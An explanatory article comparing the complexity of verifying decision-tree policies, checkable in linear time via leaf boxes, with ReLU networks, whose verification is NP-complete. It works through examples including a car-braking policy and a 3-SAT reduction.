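# Computational complexity of verifying decision trees versus ReLU neural networks

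## What does it mean to verify a policy, and how is the difficulty measured?

A policy is a function that maps an observed state to an action. The state might be the position and speed of a cart, and the action a push to the left or right. When a machine-learning algorithm produces the policy, nobody has written down the rule it follows, and good test results are weak evidence about untested states. Verification either proves that the policy never chooses a forbidden action in a given region of states, or finds a state in that region where it does.

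How hard it is to verify a policy depends on the policy's form. A computer can verify a single decision tree in time linear in the size of the tree. For a ReLU neural network, the same problem is NP-complete, which most computer scientists take to mean that no algorithm solves every case quickly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) proposed learning decision trees for control tasks, including a toy version of Pong, because trees are efficient to verify. Both complexity results depend on exactly how the model and the question are defined, so those definitions come first.

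### Trees, ensembles and networks

A car's state might have two features, the distance x₁ to the vehicle ahead in metres and the speed x₂ in metres per second, and its policy might have two actions, accelerate and brake. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a policy as a mapping from tuples of state variables to actions, and a learning algorithm can treat the variables as features and the actions as labels.

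A **decision tree** is a binary tree of tests whose leaves give the output. Unless stated otherwise, each test compares one feature with a threshold. In the car example, a tree could brake if x₁ ≤ 20. Otherwise, it would accelerate if x₂ ≤ 30 and brake if not. This tree has three leaves and two tests. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests, because every inner node has exactly two children.

The inputs that reach one leaf form its **leaf box**. Each test on the path to the leaf narrows the interval of one feature, so the box has one interval per feature. The leaf that accelerates has the box x₁ > 20, x₂ ≤ 30, with no lower limit on x₂. Leaf boxes never overlap, and together they cover every state. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) write each box as a product of d half-open intervals, where d is the number of features.

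A **tree ensemble** is a set of K trees whose outputs are combined by addition or voting. Suppose one tree outputs +1 if x₁ > 20 and −1 otherwise, a second outputs +1 if x₂ ≤ 30 and −1 otherwise, and the car accelerates when the sum is positive. Together, these two stumps (trees with a single test) give the same policy as the three-leaf tree. Chen and colleagues define an ensemble's output as the sign of such a sum, which covers both random forests and gradient-boosted trees.

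An **oblique split** tests a weighted sum of several features. For example, the driver's two-second rule is "Brake if x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 0". Its boundary is a slanted line in the plane, or a tilted hyperplane when there are more features. The inputs that reach a leaf then form a region with slanted sides instead of a box.

A **ReLU network** passes the features through layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant and outputs max(0, z). A small network for the car is

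f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − 3 · max(0, x₂ − 30),

with the rule that the car accelerates when f(x) > 0. The list saying which hidden neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern, and once it is fixed the network is linear: with both neurons on, f(x) = x₁ − 5x₂ + 90, and with only the first on, f(x) = x₁ − 2x₂. A policy with more than two actions commonly has one output per action and picks the action with the largest.

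Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first computes max(x₁, x₂) exactly. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it outputs 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93), all close to the maximum. But none of these samples lies in the region where no hidden neuron has a positive output. At (−10, −10), which is in that region, the network returns 0.07, while the maximum is −10.

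Five letters describe the size of these models. The literature uses the same letters for different things, and n is the worst offender.

| Letter | Meaning | Chen and colleagues | Bollig |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | leaves per tree | n (in their algorithm for one tree, n counts all nodes) | – |
| K | trees in the ensemble | K | – |
| d | input features | d | m |
| n | neurons per hidden layer | – | n (the neurons of any layer) |
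| ℓ | layers, including the output layer | – | ℓ |

The letter m can also be confusing, because Chen and colleagues use it for the number of vertices in a graph they build from the leaves. The number of layers, ℓ, does not include the inputs. The small network for the car therefore has d = 2, n = 2 and ℓ = 2, and "one hidden layer" means the same as "2-layer network".

### The verification query

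A verification query has three ingredients: a function f, a region X of inputs and a set F of forbidden outputs. The question is

Is there an x in X such that f(x) is in F?

The region X is a box or, more generally, the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. An input that makes the answer yes is a counterexample.

Let X be the set of states with a distance of 10 to 25 metres and a speed of 20 to 35 metres per second, and suppose the car must not accelerate in any of them. The three-leaf tree fails because it accelerates at (22, 25). The two-second rule passes because x₁ − 2x₂ is at most 25 − 40 = −15 in X, so the car always brakes there. The small network passes for the same reason. Its first neuron stays off throughout X, and the second can only lower the output.

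Local robustness is a special case, which Chen and colleagues pose as a yes/no question: does some x′ within distance ε of the state x have f(x′) ≠ f(x)? They measure distance by the largest change in any single feature, so the region is a box with sides of length 2ε around x, and the forbidden outputs are all actions other than the present one. For the tree at (22, 25), the answer is no for ε = 1 and yes for ε = 2, because the tree brakes at a distance of 20 metres. Repeating the query in a binary search over ε finds the smallest change that flips the action, so the yes/no form gives almost as much information. Bollig's version adds up the changes over all features, which makes the region a diamond that linear inequalities can also describe.

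Some desirable properties fit less directly. In Bollig's example, fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. This property compares two inputs, so the query has to contain the network twice.

Papers phrase the query in several ways. *Fast and Complete* (2020) asks for a proof that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region, after folding the linear condition on the outputs into the network's last layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether the network maps one polyhedron into another. VNN-LIB, the common file format for such problems, states linear constraints on inputs and outputs, and the answer is SAT or UNSAT, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. If the constraints describe the forbidden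 behaviour, SAT means that a counterexample exists. These versions ask the same question, but "yes" means that the property holds in some and is violated in others, which matters for the complexity classes.

### P, NP and the direction of the claim

The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than sᵏ for inputs of size s and some constant k. NP, as described in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds. Similarly, finding a counterexample x to a verification query can be hard, but checking one only requires confirming that x lies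 in X and running the policy once.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all the others. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open question of P versus NP. Most experts expect that none does; the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the odds at 96%. If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness rules out polynomial time. Many papers on verification take it to mean that a problem needs exponential time, which is a stronger claim and has not held up well. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas requires exponential time.

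The opposite question is whether the policy is safe on X, and a counterexample is evidence that the answer is no. Problems whose no-answers have evidence of this kind make up the class coNP. Bollig states that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. So *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, which reports that verification is coNP-hard, does not contradict papers that call it NP-complete. An algorithm that always answers correctly takes the same time on both versions, since it only has to swap yes and no. But while a counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most theorists believe, then some safe networks have none.

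A counting problem is to find the number of solutions, for instance the number of grid points at which the car brakes. The counting versions of NP problems form the class #P, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

Parameterized complexity studies how one chosen number, such as the input dimension d, affects the running time. For a model of size 1,000 with ten features, 2ᵈ times the size is about a million steps, while the size to the power d is 10³⁰. Both are polynomial in the size once d is fixed, but only the first is practical here. If a problem is W[1]-hard in d, researchers believe that no algorithm can achieve the first kind of bound, even with another function of d in place of 2ᵈ. NP-hardness does not settle whether such a bound is possible because the standard reductions let the input dimension grow without restriction, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope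 Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out.

### The size of the written-down model

"Linear" and "polynomial" mean linear or polynomial in the length of the description that the verifier receives. For a tree, the description lists the tests and the leaves. For a network, Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, counts the neurons and the nonzero weights and constants, and separately tracks how many bits each number takes. Bollig counts the bits directly.

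How the input is described can change a problem's complexity class. *Hyperlyve* (2026) deals with ReLU networks that serve as stability certificates for a controlled system. Such a network has to output zero at the system's rest point and a positive number everywhere else in a region. Deciding whether it does so is coNP-complete, but the problem is in P if the input also lists the corners of every activation region, which is a set of network inputs that share an activation pattern. Both descriptions specify the same function, but the second is longer, possibly by an enormous factor, and already contains the result of the hard computation.

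A decision tree is like that second description because it lists its regions leaf by leaf. A verifier that runs in time linear in the size of the tree is therefore fast only if the tree is small, and a tree may be much larger or smaller than a network that computes the same policy.

### The worst case and the typical case

Both results describe the worst case, but the result for trees is more informative because its linear bound holds for every tree. NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm is both correct and polynomial-time on every network. It doesn't establish whether the networks people train are among the hard ones. A complete verifier, which always answers correctly given enough time, may finish quickly on many of them. An incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time by solving an easier approximation, but it sometimes returns "unknown".

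Verifying ReLU networks can remain hard after small random changes to their weights, so the difficulty isn't limited to networks with precisely aligned weights. Soltanalian showed this with a model in which an adversary picks a network, random noise slightly shifts every weight and constant, and the verifier has to handle the result. Even at a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1), no complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every network the adversary could choose, unless randomized algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. One hidden layer is enough for this result, with at most three inputs to each neuron.

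The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. It uses only formulas that either can be fully satisfied or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment of the variables. The network's largest output therefore lies above or below the safety threshold by a margin proportional to the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level it stays smaller than the margin. With 64 clauses or more, the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability above 0.9996.

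So the hard networks are not anomalies of that particular kind, but an adversary still designed them. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. No theorem of this type could show that, because training does not select networks the way an adversary does. Verification competitions provide more direct evidence, and Soltanalian notes that difficulty in them varies substantially between benchmarks.

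## Why can a single decision tree be checked in linear time?

A decision tree chooses the same action throughout each leaf's box, so a computer can answer a verification query by visiting each leaf once and checking whether its box overlaps the query region. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* verified single trees before Chen and colleagues published a linear-time algorithm that also finds the smallest change to a state that flips the action.

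### From the tree to its boxes

The algorithm starts at the root with the whole space, which means an interval from −∞ to ∞ for every feature, and then walks down the tree. Suppose a node tests whether feature t is at most η, and the node's interval for that feature is (l, r], where the round bracket excludes the endpoint and the square one includes it. Then

- the left child, which receives the states that pass the test, gets (l, min(r, η)],
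- the right child gets (max(l, η), r].

Both children copy the other d − 1 intervals. If an interval is empty, a test contradicts an earlier one on the same path, and no state can reach that part of the tree. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes and each box has d intervals, so this step takes O(nodes × d) time.

For example, one version of the car's policy is a tree with five leaves. The root tests whether the distance x₁ is at most 20 metres. If it is, the car accelerates at speeds x₂ up to 8 metres per second, so that it can creep forward in traffic, and brakes at higher speeds. Beyond 20 metres, it accelerates at speeds up to 30 metres per second. Above that speed, it brakes if the distance is at most 70 metres and accelerates otherwise. As in the previous section, the query is whether the car ever accelerates at a distance of 10 to 25 metres and a speed of 20 to 35 metres per second.

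| Leaf | Distance x₁ | Speed x₂ | Action | Overlap with the query box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−∞, 20] | (−∞, 8] | accelerate | none |
| B | (−∞, 20] | (8, ∞) | brake | [10, 20] × [20, 35] |
| C | (20, ∞) | (−∞, 30] | accelerate | (20, 25] × [20, 30] |
| D | (20, 70] | (30, ∞) | brake | (20, 25] × (30, 35] |
| E | (70, ∞) | (30, ∞) | accelerate | none |

The path to leaf D tests the distance twice. The root raises the lower end of the interval to 20, and the last test lowers the upper end to 70.

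For each feature, the verifier takes the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends. If the resulting interval is empty for any feature, the boxes don't overlap. Leaf A doesn't overlap the query box because of its speed range, and leaf E doesn't because of its distance range. Leaf C accelerates and overlaps the query box, so every state in the overlap is a counterexample, for instance (22, 25). If the query box stopped at 20 metres, leaf C wouldn't overlap it either, and the five comparisons would prove that the car always brakes in it.

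The query box can have any side lengths, including zero or infinity. Chen and colleagues use this to find features that don't matter for a given state, by letting one feature take every possible value while holding the others fixed. In the example, the distance doesn't matter at 6 metres per second, since leaves A and C both accelerate. The car would therefore accelerate even with the next bumper half a metre away, which is the kind of flaw verification should find.

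### The distance to the nearest change of action

For local robustness, the verifier needs the distance from a state x to each leaf box. If the box has the interval (lⱼ, rⱼ] for feature j, that feature has to change by

δⱼ = 0 if lⱼ < xⱼ ≤ rⱼ,
δⱼ = xⱼ − rⱼ if xⱼ > rⱼ,
δⱼ = lⱼ − xⱼ if xⱼ ≤ lⱼ.

The distance to the box is the largest of these d numbers, and the distance to the nearest change of action is the minimum over all leaves with a different action:

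r* = min over leaves with another action of max(δ₁, …, δ_d).

At (14, 33) the example tree brakes, because the state lies in leaf B. The leaves that accelerate are A, C and E. Reaching them takes changes of (0, 25), (6, 3) and (56, 0), so the distances are 25, 6 and 56, and r* = 6. The car would accelerate if it were 3 metres per second slower and slightly more than 6 metres further back, since leaf C excludes a distance of exactly 20 metres. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) handles this by adding a tiny constant to the change on that side of the box. Comparing metres with metres per second also requires a common scale, and Chen and colleagues rescale their datasets to the range from 0 to 1.

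The whole check takes O(leaves × d) time whether the distance is the largest change, the sum of the changes (9 for leaf C) or the ordinary Euclidean distance (about 6.7). In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find the nearest point of a box by moving each coordinate separately to the closest end of its interval, and this point is the nearest under all three measures. The boxes don't depend on the state, so a verifier that checks thousands of states computes them once and repeats only the distance step.

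### Removing the factor d

For a single state, the verifier can keep one list of current bounds instead of writing down complete boxes, because a child's box differs from its parent's in one interval. The faster version of the algorithm, in the appendix of Chen and colleagues, changes one entry in this list at each step down the tree and restores it on the way back up. It also tracks p, the largest change that any feature has needed so far. When a new interval excludes the state's value, the algorithm compares the gap between them with p and keeps the larger. Intervals only shrink along a path, so gaps only grow, and the algorithm never has to lower p or recheck the other features.

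For the state (14, 33), p stays at 0 on the left of the root because 14 ≤ 20. At leaf A, p rises to 25, the best distance so far. Leaf B doesn't count because it has the same action as the state. On the right of the root, p is 6. Leaf C needs a speed change of only 3, so p stays at 6, which replaces 25 as the best distance. Leaf D brakes, so it doesn't count either, and at leaf E p is 56, which is no improvement. The best distance must start at infinity. The published pseudocode starts it at 0, so it would stay at 0.

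Each node now takes a constant number of steps, so the total is O(nodes), plus the one-time setup of the list. For a tree with 1,000 leaves on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 features, the first version writes about 3.1 million interval ends, while the second changes 1,998. A yes/no query can use the same walk, entering only the children whose boxes intersect the query box.

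### Why no search is needed

Verification of tree models relies on three facts: the boxes cover the input space, they are pairwise disjoint, and the prediction is constant within each box. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) prove these facts for ensembles in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*. In an ensemble, each box is the intersection of one leaf box per tree, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. In a single tree, the boxes are the L leaf boxes.

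The leaves cover the whole input space, so any counterexample must lie in one of them. If the overlap check fails for every leaf, this proves that no counterexample exists. Each leaf predicts a single action, so its label gives the action for all of the infinitely many states in it. The leaves don't need to be disjoint for the yes/no answer, but they will for counting.

These facts alone would not give a fast algorithm. They help because a tree's description already lists its regions, which a network's does not.

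The last reason is that the regions are boxes. Whether two boxes overlap in one feature does not affect whether they overlap in another, so the verifier can check for overlap with d independent comparisons. It never has to try a value for one feature to see what that implies for the rest.

The same approach works for questions about two trees. If each tree has L leaves, there are L² pairs of leaf boxes, and the trees represent the same policy exactly when the two boxes in every overlapping pair have the same action. An earlier method made this problem harder than necessary by converting each tree into a shortest logical formula. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show that this conversion can take exponential time and space, and that some implementations could report two equivalent trees as different. They replace it with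 algorithms that are polynomial in the size of the trees and run orders of magnitude faster on trees that trigger the earlier method's worst case.

### Regions with slanted sides

Many natural safety rules relate several features, and comparing intervals is no longer enough to check them. For example, the car should brake whenever it is less than half a second behind the vehicle ahead, at speeds from 10 to 50 metres per second. This region satisfies x₁ ≤ x₂/2. The smallest box around it runs from 0 to 25 metres and from 10 to 50 metres per second. The box overlaps leaf C, where the car accelerates, so the interval test would raise an alarm.

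A linear program gives the correct answer. For each leaf with a forbidden action, the verifier checks whether any point satisfies both the region's inequalities and the leaf box's bounds, of which there are at most 2d. In leaf C the distance exceeds 20 metres, so the rule would require a speed above 40, but the leaf allows at most 30. Leaf A's speeds are also too low, and leaf E would require a speed above 140. None of the three linear programs has a solution, so the tree obeys the rule.

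Strict bounds such as x₁ > 20 need a small adjustment, because linear programs only allow "at least" and "at most". The verifier can compute the largest s with x₁ ≥ 20 + s, and the leaf overlaps the region only if this s is positive.

The check now requires solving one linear program per leaf, or L in total, each in time polynomial in the size of the region's description and the number of features. The total time is therefore still polynomial, though no longer strictly linear. The same argument applies to trees with oblique splits, whose leaves have slanted sides.

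### How much of the region is unsafe?

A counterexample shows that a policy can fail, but not how often. Zhao and colleagues consider this a serious gap, since many models used as fairness benchmarks violate fairness, and a developer learns little from one more counterexample. For a single tree and a query box of positive, finite size, computing the exact share of violating inputs takes little more work than finding the yes/no answer. The verifier multiplies the side lengths of each forbidden overlap, adds the products and divides by the volume of the query box.

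In the car example, the query box has an area of 15 × 15 = 225. Leaf C is the only accelerating leaf that overlaps it, and the overlap has an area of 5 × 10 = 50, so the car wrongly accelerates in 22% of the box. The braking leaves B and D cover the other 150 and 25. Because leaf boxes never overlap, the verifier can add their volumes within the query box without counting any state twice.

This share treats all states in the box as equally likely, but in real traffic some are more likely than others. If the features vary independently and their distributions are known, the verifier can replace each side length with the probability that the feature falls in that interval. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) uses such probabilities to measure how reliably a classifier handles noisy inputs. Suppose the car's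 sensors report (14, 33), with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviations are 5 metres and 3 metres per second. The true state lies in leaf C with probability 0.115 × 0.159, or about 1.8%, and the other two accelerating leaves are so far away that their probabilities are negligible. So the tree would choose a different action for the true state about once in 55 such readings. If the errors are correlated, the probabilities can't simply be multiplied, and Schweimer and Scher instead integrate a multivariate normal distribution over each box.

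Their method cuts the space along every threshold in the tree, which gives nine cells for the car instead of five leaf boxes. For a tree that tests each of 20 features once, it would give 2²⁰ cells, about a million, although the tree has only 21 leaves. Using the leaf boxes directly avoids this growth.

### The same questions for trees and networks

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines whether the common belief that decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks has a counterpart in complexity theory. It compares how hard it is to answer the same questions about each type of model, with all features and outputs restricted to 0 or 1.

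The tree-like models are free binary decision diagrams. Like a decision tree, such a diagram consists of tests, but its branches may merge, and no path may test the same feature twice. Decision trees are the special case without merging. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, which here means ReLU networks whose final step turns the output into 0 or 1. A perceptron has no hidden layer and compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

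| Question | Free binary decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k flipped features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do the values of certain features guarantee the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs have output 1, with some features fixed? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Do some k features suffice to guarantee the output? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

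The class Σ₂ᵖ in the last row contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Theorists believe it is larger than NP.

The first question is local robustness, with distance measured by the number of features flipped. The proof in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* works from the leaves up, computing for each node the fewest flips needed to reach a different output from there. A leaf with a different output gets 0 and any other leaf gets ∞. At a test, one child matches the input's current value and the other requires a flip, so the node gets the smaller of the matching child's number and the other child's number plus one. Because no path tests a feature twice, the flips never contradict each other, and the root's number is the fewest flips that change the output. This takes linear time, even when branches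 merge.

The second question is a verification query whose region fixes some features and leaves the others free. An algorithm can answer it for a diagram by deleting the branches that contradict the fixed values and checking whether all the leaves that are still reachable give the same output.

Counting is the Boolean version of adding volumes. In a tree with d features, a leaf at the end of h tests receives 2^(d−h) inputs, and the total is a sum over the leaves. The perceptron's result in this row also shows why the volume calculation needs a box-shaped query region. Counting the 0/1 inputs on one side of a single slanted boundary is #P-complete, so with such a region the count would be hard even for a tree with one leaf. A polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired for perceptrons, but Barceló and colleagues show that this is impossible for multilayer perceptrons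 under standard assumptions.

Trees lose their advantage over linear models in the last row. Checking whether a given set of features guarantees the output is easy for a tree, but finding the smallest such set is NP-complete. There are exponentially many candidate sets, and the tree doesn't contain an explicit list of them as it does of its regions.

The way the region is described can also make the problem hard again. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys such results and includes a version of the first question that allows only plausible inputs. If a ReLU network determines which inputs are plausible, this version is NP-complete even for free binary decision diagrams.

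For networks, settling for an approximate answer does not help in general. Artelt and colleagues consider the task of bringing a network's output close to a desired value with few changes to the input. They score each solution by its squared error plus a penalty for the changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. Their proof covers ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs and a single hidden layer.

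## Why is checking a ReLU network NP-complete?

Fixing the activation pattern of a ReLU network reduces the query for that pattern to one linear program, but the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

That alone doesn't make verification hard, since an algorithm might not need to check every pattern. Proving NP-completeness requires showing that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published proofs of both in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. Both proofs had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

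### Evidence for a yes-answer

The obvious evidence is a counterexample x, which Katz and colleagues used to argue that the problem is in NP. A computer can check x by running the network once, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits in x. However, membership in NP also requires the length of the evidence to be polynomial in the length of the query. The features are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and Katz and colleagues did not rule out a network whose only counterexamples need exponentially many digits or have no finite description.

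Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as evidence instead. It takes one bit per hidden neuron, so its length is never a problem. Given the pattern, the verifier replaces each neuron, with weighted sum z and output y, by linear conditions:

- if the neuron is on, z ≥ 0 and y = z,
- if the neuron is off, z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

The conditions for a given pattern of on and off neurons, together with the inequalities for the query region and the forbidden outputs, form a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the query. Any solution contains a counterexample. Conversely, every counterexample turns each neuron on or off, so it satisfies the linear program for the pattern it produces. When z = 0, the neuron can be treated as either on or off because both cases give the same output.

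The small network for the car was

f(x) = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − 3 · max(0, x₂ − 30),

and the car accelerates when f(x) > 0. Suppose that it must not accelerate at a distance of 60 to 100 metres and a speed of 31 to 35 metres per second. The pattern "both neurons on" is evidence that it does. It gives the conditions

x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ − 30 ≥ 0, 60 ≤ x₁ ≤ 100, 31 ≤ x₂ ≤ 35, x₁ − 5x₂ + 90 > 0,

and the state (100, 31) meets them all, with an output of 35. The other three patterns lead nowhere. The second neuron can't be off at speeds above 30, and if only the second is on, the output is negative. A verifier that has the right pattern solves one linear program, while a verifier without it may have to try all four.

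The linear program also supplies a step missing from the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. So whenever a counterexample exists, a short one exists too, as *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) concludes. The counterexample was therefore suitable evidence after all. The extended version of the Reluplex paper, published in 2021, still lacked this step.

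The same proof covers every activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, because the evidence can record which piece each neuron uses. It also covers safety rules that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For each "or", the evidence records one alternative that holds.

One can also write the query as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a 0/1 variable that selects one of its two cases. This encoding needs a constant that the absolute value of z never exceeds. Such a constant is only certain to exist if the query region limits every input, so Sälzer and Lange don't rely on it for their general proof.

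### From a logical formula to a network

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values to the variables makes every clause true.

A reduction translates each 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a network and a query whose answer is yes exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time algorithm for answering these queries would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

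The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of a variable with input x has the value 1 − x. For each clause, one neuron subtracts the values of the three literals from 1 and applies the ReLU. For the clause "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", it computes

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

This is 0 if at least one literal is true and 1 if all three are false, so it works as a penalty for a false clause.

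The reduction would be almost finished if the inputs could only be 0 or 1, but the network accepts all real numbers, and values between 0 and 1 can avoid the penalties. When every input is ½, every literal has the value ½, the three literals of a clause sum to 1.5, and no penalty neuron turns on, even if no assignment makes the formula true. The query region can't exclude such inputs, because any set described by a list of linear inequalities that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them.

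The network itself therefore has to distinguish 0 and 1 from the values in between. Two neurons per variable are enough for this:

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = |x − ½|.

For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only at 0 and 1.

For a formula with d variables and c clauses, the network adds up the values |xᵢ − ½| and subtracts the penalties. The query is whether its output can reach d/2 when every input lies between 0 and 1. The sum of the |xᵢ − ½| reaches d/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the penalties can only lower the result. The output is therefore d/2 exactly at the assignments that make every clause true. The network has a single layer of 2d + c hidden neurons, so it takes little longer to write down than the formula.

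### The flaw in the first reduction

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to deal with values between 0 and 1. For each input, their network computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

with a very small ε, and the query required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. But for any x between ε and 1 − ε both neurons are off, and the result is 0, which the query accepts. With ε = 0.1, the result is 0.1 at x = 0, 0.05 at x = 0.05, and 0 at x = 0.2 and x = 0.5. Every input from 0 to 1 passes, so the test excludes nothing. The input with ½ everywhere then meets all the conditions, and the reduction gives the answer yes for every formula, including those that no assignment makes true.

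Sälzer and Lange repair the flaw with a small change. They set ε to ½, which turns the expression into |x − ½|, and require it to equal its largest possible value, ½, instead of accepting every value up to ½. The 2021 version of the Reluplex paper also fixes the flaw, in a slightly different way.

A second hardness proof, by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), had a related problem. It kept only the sign of each number, so every negative number counted as "false". But if the network adds 2 to −3 and to −1, the first sum is negative and the second is positive, so the two numbers can't be treated as the same. Sälzer and Lange doubted both proofs but saw no reason to doubt the theorem in either case.

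### Two clauses, traced

Take the formula

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃).

The first clause gives the penalty max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). For the second, 1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃) simplifies to x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1. The network is therefore

f(x) = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) − max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

It has eight hidden neurons, two for each variable and one for each clause, and the query asks whether the output can reach 1.5.

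| Input | Sum of the distances from ½ | First penalty | Second penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, ½, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assignment (1, 1, 0) makes X₁ and X₂ true. Both clauses contain X₂, so neither clause's neuron turns on, and the output reaches 1.5. With (1, 0, 1), X₁ makes the first clause true, but all three literals of the second are false. The second clause's penalty is 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output drops to 0.5.

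The last two rows show why values in between don't help. Raising x₂ from 0 to ½ halves the second penalty, but x₂'s distance from ½ falls by as much as the penalty does. Setting all inputs to ½ removes both penalties but also reduces the sum of the distances to zero.

If an output of at least 1.5 means "accelerate", this network is a policy with three features and two actions. Checking that it never accelerates is equivalent to checking that the formula has no satisfying assignment.

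### How simple can the network be?

The reduction needs only one hidden layer and one output, so shallow networks are already hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange also restrict the weights. The networks in their first reductions use particular numbers such as ½ and −1, which a trained network is unlikely to contain in just this combination. They show that any three values −a, 0 and b are enough, where a and b are positive rational numbers, at the cost of a few more layers. With a = b = 1, for example, the test for truth values becomes

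1 − max(0, −x) − max(0, x) = 1 − |x|,

which is zero exactly at 1 and −1, so −1 takes over the role of "false". Rounding all weights to three values therefore doesn't make verification easy in general. Nor does removing most of the connections: the problem remains NP-hard if every neuron has at most two inputs with non-zero weights.

Making the layers narrow doesn't make checking easier either, if the network can be deep. The reduction above uses one input and two neurons per variable, which is impossible when every layer has at most four neurons. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead packs the whole assignment into the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

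The network extracts the digits one at a time. A small subnetwork outputs 1 for x up to ½ and 3 for x from ¾, and its output rises linearly in between. For x = 7/16 it outputs 1, the first digit. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting this digit gives 3/4, whose first digit is 3. The gap between ½ and ¾ is essential because a ReLU network's output is continuous, whereas the first digit in ordinary binary jumps from 0 to 1 at ½.

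For each clause in turn, the network then sets a flag to ¾ and clears it if one of the digits makes the clause true. Bournez and colleagues trace the formula "(Y₁ or not Y₂) and (not Y₁ or Y₂)", with two literals per clause for brevity. For 7/16, the first flag clears and the second doesn't, so the output is ¾. For 5/16, which means "true, true", both flags clear and the output is 0. The number of layers grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses, so the network is very deep but still of polynomial size.

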